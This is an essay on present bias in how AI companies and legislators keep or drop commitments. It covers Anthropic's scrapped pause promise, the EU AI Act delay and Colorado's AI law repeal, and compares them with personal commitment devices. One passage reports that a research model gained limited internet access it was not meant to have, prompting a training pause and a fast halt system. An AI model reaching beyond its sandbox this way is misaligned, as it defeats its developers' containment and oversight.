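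Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an unnamed board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Karnofsky uses almost the same phrase in his post. It comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and block their own ears with wax. When he begged them to let him go, they tied him tighter. Economists often use the story to explain commitment devices. The story fits Anthropic's policy badly, because the company had nobody who could refuse to release it. Its own board could approve a change at any time, after consulting a separate trust that has the power to appoint directors.

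The first of the company's three main reasons concerned rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protection would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity.

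The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but that these results did not show the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still unclear. By the time such a trial ends, more powerful models are available. A company that paused on such evidence would have had trouble persuading others to pause too.

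The third reason is that the old rule gave Anthropic an incentive to find that no model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that one had would have obliged it to pause or slow down. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to reach that conclusion, though he doesn't think the company ever made an unreasonable call. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold from the policy.

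The higher levels would have been very hard to meet. Most people understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protection against state-backed thieves, and the research institute RAND had judged the highest such level of security "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that protection in time without a pause that might last for years. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the capability thresholds within two years.

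### Was it a broken promise?

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had never thought a pause was likely. They argue that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to play down the extra risk from its own models. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why, which they think was the best option.

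Williams and Freund still expect the change to make the release of unacceptably dangerous models more likely. A report that admits to high risk and justifies going ahead will not cause the scandal that breaking the old promise would have. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Williams and Freund suggest it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Neither promise would have put it far behind its rivals, so competition is a weak reason for leaving them out.

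Other critics focus more on who had relied on the old policy than on whether the new one is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far Anthropic broke its promises and how far it had benefited from people's reactions to them. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalls employees saying, on more than a dozen occasions, that the policy tied the company to a mast. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it couldn't. At least one sceptic, in a discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, had already called the presentation misleading, arguing that the policy didn't strictly require a pause and that Anthropic probably wouldn't choose one.

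The company very likely benefited from its promise to pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He doesn't name the promise, but it was among the best known of these practices. Someone who took a job there in 2024 because of the promise has a fair complaint, even if the new policy is wiser.

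### Present bias or competition?

An example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose a pause brings the company an immediate loss of 10, in sales and competitive position, and a later benefit of 12 if rivals also pause but only 6 if they don't. A company with a β of 0.75 is sure its rivals will pause, so it plans to pause too, since 12 is more than 10. When the time comes, it values the later benefit at only 9 (0.75 × 12), so it doesn't pause.

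A company with a β of 1 could make the same promise and then withdraw it, so an outside observer could not tell it apart from the present-biased company. If it thinks at first that there is an 80 per cent chance of its rivals pausing, it expects a benefit of 10.8 and makes the promise. If it later puts the chance at 20 per cent, it expects a benefit of 7.2 and withdraws the promise.

Some details of the case fit competition better than present bias. People with present bias give in when a burden is immediate, which meant within minutes or days in the experiments that Laibson and Maxted reviewed. Anthropic dropped its promise when the thresholds might still have been two years away, and Karnofsky had been arguing for the change for about a year. He does describe the old policy as a daily burden on the company's planning, so the promise was already causing some difficulty, but the company did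 not yet have to pause.

How much the company gave up also matters. Akerlof always meant to send his friend's box the next day and never decided against sending it. A company that was naive about its own present bias would likewise have skipped this pause and promised to observe the next one. Anthropic withdrew the promise for every future threshold. It still promises to delay in two cases, both of which depend on its rivals. It will delay if it has a clear lead in building a model that can automate AI research, for as long as it keeps that lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

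Competition doesn't explain everything, though. Karnofsky denies that the company had recently discovered that regulation was unlikely, and attributes the change mainly to flaws in the policy's design. If he is right, little had happened to lower the company's expectations of its rivals. Its failure to define ASL-4 is also suspicious. Anthropic put off the definition in 2023 and still had no clear one when it abandoned ASL-4. A company that delays unpleasant work would behave like this, but so would one that didn't know what to write.

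Anthropic may never have firmly planned to pause. Karnofsky recalls that in 2023 he already thought it unrealistic to protect models from states if progress was fast, and expected that people would eventually "figure something out". If Anthropic's executives thought the same, the promise expressed a hope, and giving it up does not show that they began to weigh the present differently. Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the promise, so its policy may also have changed because different people were in charge.

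Records from 2023 could help settle this. If executives sincerely expected to pause alone and had accounted for rivals continuing, competition can't be the reason they changed their minds. If they wrote that a pause would make sense only if others joined, there is little left for present bias to explain. A researcher could also ask executives at several AI companies whether they would accept a binding pause on all the companies, starting either next month or in three years. Competition gives them no reason to prefer the later date, whereas executives with present bias would accept the later pause and find objections to the earlier one.

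The promise to delay when in the lead offers another test, because a company that is clearly ahead can't blame its rivals. That promise may soon apply. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research, as Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The threshold is roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company based its finding on what it expects from future models, and doesn't think its current models have reached that point. According to Karnofsky, crossing the equivalent line in the old policy would have required a pause or a slowdown. The old rule might not have applied yet, since it concerned existing models, but the pause or slowdown it required was much less than two years away.

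Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still listed as current by Anthropic on 2 December, requires much less. The company must pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all its important AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results for outside review. It must delay only if one of its two remaining promises to delay applies. Anthropic itself decides whether it has a clear lead, so the test depends on its honesty.

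Anthropic has so far done reasonably well with its softer goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its classifiers, almost three months early. That supports Karnofsky's view that people work harder towards goals they can reach. But the company chose those goals partly because it thought it could meet them, and none required it to stop.

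### Asking for outside limits

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon become largely automated and speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that a slowdown would at least be possible, but they did not ask for a pause.

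The statement attributes the problem to competition, which discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved. People without present bias could also sign a statement like this. Its request covers everyone, and people worried about their own employer's self-control would also have had reason to ask for limits on that employer alone.

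In September Amodei went further, proposing that companies admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China. On 30 November he outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems could be used to build their successors. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers impossible and undesirable.

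Under the proposed speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). It is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a different step, a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

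Competition would explain the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90, because a company that fears falling behind will accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. A company with present bias might also choose a short wait now and support a long one that begins only once Congress passes a law. Still, these delays show that a company can slow down a little without waiting for a law. Investors did not seem to mind. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

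The proposal has had a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026). Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve its own interests. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post likewise asks who would gain most. An established company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a new one, so the rules might protect it from newcomers.

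The objection is plausible for those parts of the plan, but less so for the speed limit. A compulsory wait hurts the company with the strongest model most, because the others can use the time to catch up. The critics could test their suspicion by checking whether a bill spares small developers and who would set its thresholds. Amodei's motives matter less, since a self-interested company can propose a good rule.

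His critics can also point out that Anthropic has been speeding up. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that in November the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is consistent with insincerity, but also with sincerely wanting everyone to slow down and thinking it useless to do so alone.

### OpenAI's pauses

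OpenAI has paused training twice, though no promise of this kind required it to. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding good results (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...*, 2026). A research model later gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains them without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers. It also requires a written safety argument, and a review before a model passes from researchers to other staff or from staff to the public.

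An escaped model is a visible problem that has already happened, so acting on it takes little patience. Anthropic's old promise was meant for a danger that nobody could yet see. Both pauses also lasted about two weeks or less, while Karnofsky feared one that could last years. The two pauses show that companies can stop briefly despite competition, but we can't infer much from them about longer stops.

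The new halt procedure may be more useful than the pauses themselves. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In the earlier example of someone who keeps putting off taking a task back, delay was tempting because acting was costly on the day. If stopping costs c at once and each week of delay costs x, waiting a week looks better whenever

$$\beta(c + x) < c \quad\text{or}\quad c > \frac{\beta x}{1-\beta}$$

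With a β of 0.9 and an x of 0.1, people put off stopping only if it costs more than 0.9. Anything that lowers the cost below that therefore removes the temptation to delay. OpenAI's system saves the trouble of shutting down many separate jobs, but somebody still has to give the order, and idle computers and a shrinking lead still cost money.

### What an outside enforcer adds

The most obvious advantage of an enforcer is that a company can't release itself from its promise. In the pause example, the company with a β of 0.75 carried on because it valued a later benefit of 12 at only 9, less than the immediate cost of 10. An immediate fine of anything over 1 would change its decision. Binding its rivals would not, because it already expected them to pause. The company with a β of 1 carries on only because it isn't sure its rivals will stop. Once it is sure, it expects the full 12 and pauses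 without a fine. If it could do better by carrying on while they stopped, like the two firms in the first example of competition, it would need a fine as well. A law that fines every company that carries on would cover all these cases, so legislators don't have to know which explanation is right.

An enforcer can also consider benefits that a company ignores. Anthropic would bear most of the cost of its own pause, but most of the people the pause protected from a catastrophe would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. Even a patient company with no rivals might therefore pause too rarely.

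Outsiders have less reason to avoid declaring a threshold crossed, but they may not find it any easier to judge whether one has been. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's warning threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

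METR had no power to act on its findings, or even to publish all of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That may be a good reason, but the removal leaves the public unable to check the conclusion. A government inspector could see the same evidence in confidence and still order a company to stop.

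Existing law may already have had a small effect of this kind. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. A company that hides an important risk from investors can face legal action. But Anthropic had also just removed the old penalty for declaring a threshold crossed, so it is hard to know whether that change or the legal risk mattered more.

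An outside enforcer can leave itself escape clauses, as governments do when they limit their own borrowing. The enforcer also has to exist before the company reaches the threshold, and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard in *The Lord of the Rings*. Even if legislators pass a rule in time, they can later postpone it.

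## Legislators who postponed rules on high-risk AI

The European Union postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems in July 2026, six days before the first of them were due to take effect. The rules are part of the AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and gave companies at least two years to prepare. Most companies now have another 16 months to do so.

The postponement looks like present bias. In 2024 the burden of the rules and the protection they offered both lay in the future, so even a strongly present-biased legislature would have compared them fairly. By 2026 the burden was about to arrive, so such a legislature would have given it more weight relative to the protection. However, legislators don't pay to comply themselves, and they had other reasons to wait.

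### What the rules require

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component of a product, as in robot-assisted surgery. Companies must manage the risks of such systems and assess each one before selling it.

They also have to make human oversight possible. Under Article 14 of the Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, a supervisor must be able to interpret and override the system's output and stop the system safely. The supervisor must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Where a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

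These rules would keep a person able to reject what an AI system proposes, but they can't make the person use that power. Anthropic's testers could have refused every dangerous command, but they refused fewer than one in seven. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that build AI systems and doesn't deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of automation bias. An official with 200 benefit claims to check by the evening may know about this bias and still approve whatever the system recommends. By postponing the rules, legislators therefore probably gave up less human control than the wording of Article 14 suggests.

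### How the delay came about

The Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025 in a package meant to simplify the Union's digital laws, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Parliament approved it in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament press release, *AI Act*, 2026). The Council, where member governments vote, approved it on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that day. The new law took effect on 27 July.

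| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI or its output | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but AI generators already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk standalone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
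| High-risk systems built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators give two main reasons for postponing the rules on high-risk AI. The technical standards that show companies how to comply were late, and member states were late in designating the national authorities that would enforce the rules. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 had fully designated theirs by June 2026. The legislators argue that applying the rules on schedule anyway would have raised costs too much.

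Another argument for the change was Europe's competitiveness, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, doubts that the new law helps much. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the amendments leave most of them in place, so that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time". If Raposo is right, companies will have much the same complaints in late 2027.

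Other critics think the delay gives too much away. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called its combination with an older exemption "a loophole", according to Agent Liability EU. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. One unit sold before that date is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. If a company first sells a program for sorting job applications in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it, the rules will never apply to that program unless a public authority uses it. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

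The original Act included the exemption, but the delay extends it to everything companies launch in the extra 16 months. The delay also gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption within a few years. The number will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

Legislators did not simply give industry what it wanted. They gave the Commission's AI Office, which supervises some of these systems, the power to inspect premises and to fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to cooperate. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, is nearly right that nothing already in force was rolled back, but they weakened one duty that had applied since February 2025. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI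 understood it well enough, and now they only have to support the development of that understanding. This matters for oversight because someone who doesn't understand a system is unlikely to know when to override it.

### Colorado starts again

Colorado went further than the European Union and repealed its law before it took effect. The state passed one of America's first broad AI laws in May 2024, to start in February 2026, and later postponed the start to 30 June 2026. According to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout*, legislators introduced a bill to replace it on 1 May 2026, and both chambers had passed the bill by 9 May. The governor signed it on 14 May.

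Colorado's old law would have required companies to take reasonable care with high-risk systems and to assess their impact every year. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both requirements. Companies must still disclose their use of AI in important decisions and keep records. The law also provides for human review and sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It is due to start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

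Present bias could explain why Colorado moved the first date, but it explains the repeal poorly, because someone who procrastinates postpones a plan without dropping it. Competition explains the repeal better. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry had warned that companies would avoid doing business in the state. A company would lose far less business by staying out of Colorado than by staying out of the European Union, which may be why Colorado gave up more.

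The narrower law could still protect people in Colorado better. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that people can reject a modest plan in favor of an ambitious one that they never carry out. For two years Colorado had an ambitious law that protected nobody. If the narrower law takes effect on time, people will at least learn when an AI system has helped to decide something important about them.

### How a consistent group can change its mind

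A legislature can behave as if it had present bias even if none of its members does. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) study groups whose members are each consistent over time but differ in patience (δ). They prove that if such a group's choices follow a single collective ranking, and the group agrees with its members whenever they are unanimous, then either the group is inconsistent over time or one member is a dictator.

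Suppose a legislature has two members, one with a δ of 0.5 a year and the other with a δ of 0.9, and gives their interests equal weight. Something t years away then has a weight of

$$D_t = \frac{0.5^t + 0.9^t}{2}$$

which is 1 for this year, 0.7 for next year and 0.53 for the year after. The legislature can have a benefit of 10 now or 13.5 next year. The later benefit is worth only 0.7 × 13.5, or 9.45, so it takes the 10. But if it makes the same choice a year in advance, the 10 is worth 7 and the 13.5 is worth 7.16, so it plans to wait. When the year comes round, it breaks the plan.

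The impatient member always prefers the 10 and the patient member always prefers the 13.5, but how much each of them cares depends on how far away the 10 is. When it is available at once, the impatient member loses 3.25 by waiting and the patient member gains 2.15. A year ahead, the impatient member's loss has halved to about 1.63, while the patient member's gain has shrunk by only a tenth, to about 1.94. Impatient members are therefore easy to win over to a sacrifice as long as it is far away.

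The same thing happens with any two members who differ in patience. If their interests have weights w₁ and w₂, the group's discount factor between one year and the next is

$$\frac{D_{t+1}}{D_t} = \frac{w_1\delta_1^{\,t}\cdot\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2^{\,t}\cdot\delta_2}{w_1\delta_1^{\,t} + w_2\delta_2^{\,t}}$$

This is an average of the two members' discount factors, and it moves towards the patient member's as t grows. In the example it rises from 0.7 to 0.76 and then 0.81, approaching 0.9. The group is consistent only if this figure is the same every year, which requires the members to be equally patient or one of them to have all the weight. The effect also occurs over years, so it fits legislatures better than the sharp drop within minutes or days that experiments find in individuals.

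Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose on behalf of others who differed in patience. About three quarters of these planners showed present bias, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

But legislators' votes don't measure how much each member cares. In a straight majority vote between 10 now and 13.5 next year, consistent members would vote the same way however far off the choice was, so the result would never reverse. The example therefore applies to legislatures that bargain, where members who care strongly about one question can trade support on another. The European Union's institutions bargain this way a great deal.

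Voting can also produce reversals when there are more than two options, because majority preferences can form a cycle, as Jackson and Yariv show. Suppose a third of legislators rank starting a law on time first, postponing it second and weakening it third. Another third rank postponing first, weakening second and starting on time third. The rest rank weakening first, starting on time second and postponing third. Starting on time then beats postponing, postponing beats weakening, and weakening beats starting on time, each by two to one. The result depends on which options come to a vote and in what order, so it can change from one year to the next even if nobody's opinion does.

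A group can avoid the inconsistency if it is willing to change its members' weights over time. *Collective intertemporal choice* distinguishes two properties that are equivalent for an individual: time consistency, which means sticking to the plan first thought best, and time invariance, which means weighing the near and distant future in the same way at every decision. The two-member legislature could keep its plan to wait by giving the patient member 64 per cent of the weight next year instead of half. The later benefit would then be worth about 10.2, slightly more than the 10. A real legislature is unlikely to do this, because impatient members would have to accept less and less influence, and each election would bring in new members who expected an equal say.

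### What voters reward

Legislators may also neglect the future because voters do. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared government disaster spending in each American county with its votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on disaster preparation did not gain the party votes, although they estimate that each dollar prevented about $15 of future damage. The government spent about 16 times as much on relief as on preparation.

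The evidence that these voters are present-biased is weaker than the word "myopic" in the paper's title suggests. Voters rewarded relief from earlier in a president's term about as much as relief in the last year before the election. They also rewarded only money paid directly to individuals, not collective relief such as clearing debris, so they may prefer cash to public works. Almost all the preparation was public works, so the study can't show whether voters would reward preparation that paid them directly.

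Legislators may also misjudge public opinion. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research published in 2022, concludes that voters want preparation more than legislators typically think. Better polling could correct such a mistake.

Rules on high-risk AI, like flood defences, are politically weak because the harm they prevent is hard to see. Companies can easily show what an overseer costs, but nobody can identify the job applicant whom the overseer saved from a wrongful rejection. A visible disaster can increase support for prevention. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of California's voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, much of it for levees that experts had already called a "ticking time bomb".

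In the AI regulation of 2026, legislators banned AI tools that undress people in photographs, a harm that anyone can recognise, and gave companies about four months to comply. They also postponed the requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI by 16 months. This fits Sahoo's claim that governments attend to visible crises and neglect invisible risks. The different deadlines aren't strong evidence for the claim, though, because a ban on undressing tools can work without elaborate technical standards.

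Governments do sometimes accept a burden now for a benefit much later. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argues that politicians make such investments when they don't expect voters to punish them at the next election, believe the benefits will arrive, and can overcome the groups that would have to pay. The AI Act's supporters probably had little to fear from voters, few of whom follow the details of AI regulation, but they faced well-organised companies, and critics such as Raposo doubted that the rules' benefits justified the burden.

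### New information or present bias?

Missing standards are a good reason to wait. Without them, careful companies would have spent money guessing what the rules meant, and with so few authorities in place, companies that broke the rules would have faced little risk of being penalized. A legislature without present bias that learned this in 2025 might well have chosen a later date.

The Commission's first version of the delay supports this explanation. According to AI Tech Connect's *EU AI Act delay*, the rules for standalone systems could have started before December 2027, six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready. That clause makes sense if readiness is the only concern. The final law sets a fixed date instead, which gives companies certainty but means the rules can't start early, even if everything is ready by the spring.

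But the governments were partly to blame for not being ready. The Act had given them until August 2025 to designate their authorities, and most missed that deadline, which passed more than three months before the Commission proposed any delay. They then approved a postponement that they justified partly by their own lateness. They were telling the truth about not being ready, but they may have been procrastinating. Setting up an authority takes money and scarce specialists now and brings benefits later, so a government with present bias would be likely to put it off. However, a government without present bias would also have been late if it couldn't find the specialists.

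Voters also elected a new European Parliament in June 2024, between the Act's approval and the postponement. Some of the support for postponing may therefore have come from new members who never wanted the rules, rather than from present bias or new information.

Unready standards probably explain most of the 2026 vote, and worries about competitiveness contributed. Present bias more plausibly explains why governments prepared so slowly, and how they use the extra time should help show whether it did. If they were simply short of time, they should finish setting up their authorities well before December 2027 and let the rules start. Present bias becomes more likely if they do little until autumn 2027 and then ask for another delay. Late standards could force even diligent governments to delay again, so the best evidence will come from tasks that governments control themselves.

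Researchers could also ask legislators whether they would support rules that start a year after the standards are complete, first if the standards are completed next year and then if they are completed in 2032. Companies would have the same time to prepare in both cases. Legislators who accept only the later start would show the reversal that present bias predicts. If each legislator gives the same answer both times but the deals they strike still favour the later start, Jackson and Yariv's explanation would fit better. If they would accept the earlier start as long as the United States and China adopted the same rules, the reason for the delay is competition.

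Legislators who expected to be tempted to postpone the rules again in 2027 would have reason to make that difficult. The new law sets the Commission deadlines in August and September 2027 for some of its guidance, but requires only that support for the high-risk rules in general be ready "in due time". Legislators could hardly have done much more to prevent a second postponement, because the institutions that passed the law can amend it again by the same procedure.

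## People who restrict their own later choices

A legislature can repeal any rule it passes, but a person can ask someone else to enforce a restriction. For a small fee, the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines, gave savers a locked box with a slot for money, and only the bank could open it. If present bias leads people to hand tasks to AI systems against their own plans, it might help them to have someone else control a similar restriction on their AI assistant.

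### Savings, cigarettes and screen time

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) designed a savings account for *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, with the box as an optional extra. Savers chose a date or a target amount and could not withdraw anything until they reached it, except in an emergency such as a death in the family. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so people without a self-control problem had little reason to want it, unless they hoped to keep the money from their relatives.

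The bank offered the account to 710 clients, and 202 of them (28 per cent) opened one. A year later, average savings among everyone offered the account had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group. That was about four fifths of what clients had held at the start. But half the accounts never received a second deposit, and only 6 of the 62 people with a target amount reached it within the year. The account restricted withdrawals but didn't require deposits. Automatic transfers would have kept deposits coming, but only 2 of the 202 wanted them, and many said they rarely used the accounts that the money would have come from. The trial also couldn't show that the account raised average savings more than a visit from a marketer who only urged clients to save.

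Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a harsher device with the same bank. Smokers who signed a contract paid money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who failed lost all of it to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 per cent) signed. They deposited about 550 pesos ($11) on average, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. Two thirds of them failed the test.

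After a year, when no money depended on the result, the bank gave surprise tests to all the smokers it could find. In the largest round of the trial, 19 per cent of those who had been offered the contract passed, compared with 14 per cent of a control group. Giné and colleagues conclude that the contract helps people quit. But 18 per cent of the smokers who had turned it down passed, and only about a tenth of those offered it had signed, so the contract can't explain the whole gap. Some of the gap may be luck, or the offer may have prompted people to quit without signing.

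Phones can enforce limits much more easily than banks can. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and gave a random 60 per cent of them a way to set daily time limits on their apps. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, four in five of these people had to wait 2 to 20 minutes for more, or could get no more that day. They could opt out of the limits for good, but only about 4 per cent did.

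Of the people who could set limits on their use, 78 per cent set ones tight enough to restrict it and kept them to the end of the experiment, although nobody paid them to. Over 12 weeks, the group that could set limits spent 22 minutes a day less than the control group on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, a fall of 16 per cent.

Allcott and colleagues attribute 31 per cent of the time people spent on these apps to self-control problems. That is about 48 minutes a day, more than twice what the limits removed, and the difference comes from habit. In their model, a person who plans ahead values x minutes of use at u(x), but when the time comes acts as if it were worth

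$$u(x) + \gamma x$$

where γ is the strength of the temptation. Using the apps today also increases the appetite for them tomorrow. To measure this, the researchers paid a random quarter of the participants to use the apps less for three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day during those weeks, and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. The 48 minutes are the model's estimate of how much use would fall if γ were zero and habits had time to adjust.

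That estimate depends on the model's assumptions and on who chose to take part. A survey also asked participants how much they would ideally use each app and then encouraged them to set matching limits. Allcott and colleagues expect that the limits would have had less effect on their own. The 31 per cent figure also cannot be applied to chatbots, which people often use for work rather than entertainment.

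In *From Distraction to Dedication* (2025), Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell studied a gentler commitment device, an app called Pocket Points that rewards students with shop discounts for keeping their phones locked in class. Students can unlock their phones at any time. In autumn 2017 the researchers asked a random half of 1,000 students at Texas A&M University to download the app, and 53 per cent of that half used it. Students who got the request felt less distracted by their phones and somewhat more satisfied with their academic performance. They also spent less time studying on campus. Their grades rose slightly, but the difference could have been due to chance. Using the app is weak evidence that students wanted help with self-control, because anyone might accept a discount for something they already meant to do.

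### Why few people sign up

Naivety about present bias helps explain why commitment devices are rare outside experiments. But Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, shows that even people who foresee their own present bias may gain little from them.

In his main example, a person has to do an hour-long chore once. The effort is worth $20 on average but depends on how busy the day is, and any amount from $0 to $40 is equally likely. Each day of delay costs another $5. Someone who commits to doing the chore tomorrow will have to do it however busy they are, at an average cost of $20. Someone who stays free will do it on the first day when the effort is less than

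$$c^* = \beta\,(L + V)$$

where L is the $5 for another day's delay and V is the total cost they expect from the next day on.

With a β of 0.7, this threshold is about $14.70. The person spends an average of $7.30 on effort and loses $8.60 to delay, or about $16 in all. A person with no present bias would do the chore on any day when the effort was below $20, at an average total cost of $15, so present bias costs only about $1. The person is better off staying free, because committing to tomorrow would cost $4 more.

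Committing is more useful when the effort varies little from day to day. Suppose it always falls between $15 and $25. Waiting for an easier day would save little effort, but the same person, if left free, would still put the chore off on about half of all days. The total cost would be about $23, so committing to tomorrow would save $3. But arranging a contract takes time and perhaps a fee, which Laibson roughly estimates at $5, so the commitment still isn't worth making. A partly naive person who expected to have a β of 0.85 would think it saved only about 70 cents.

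Small inconveniences seem to deter people from restricting their later choices. In the smoking trial, 12 per cent signed when a bank employee would collect their deposits every week, but only 4 per cent when they had to take the money to a branch themselves. The phone limits were free and users could change them from one day to the next, so they gave up little flexibility. On average, they were willing to forgo $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

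A limit on AI could be just as cheap, but it might reduce flexibility more. Someone who blocks a chatbot on Sunday doesn't know whether on Wednesday they will need to write a letter they could easily manage themselves or fill in a tax form in a foreign language. A narrower limit would be easier to accept. For example, a student could block finished answers to course exercises but still ask for explanations or help with the tax form.

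### Contracts that fail and contracts nobody needs

Signing up for a commitment account can leave people worse off than doing nothing. *When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) describes an account that John and another Philippine bank offered to low-income people. It required regular deposits, and clients set their own penalty for missing them, with the money going to charity. Of those offered the account, 27 per cent opened one. The offer raised average savings almost three times as much as a lock on withdrawals like the Green Bank's. However, 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most clients either stopped after the opening deposit or completed the plan. Bad luck probably didn't cause most of the defaults, because it would have made more people stop partway.

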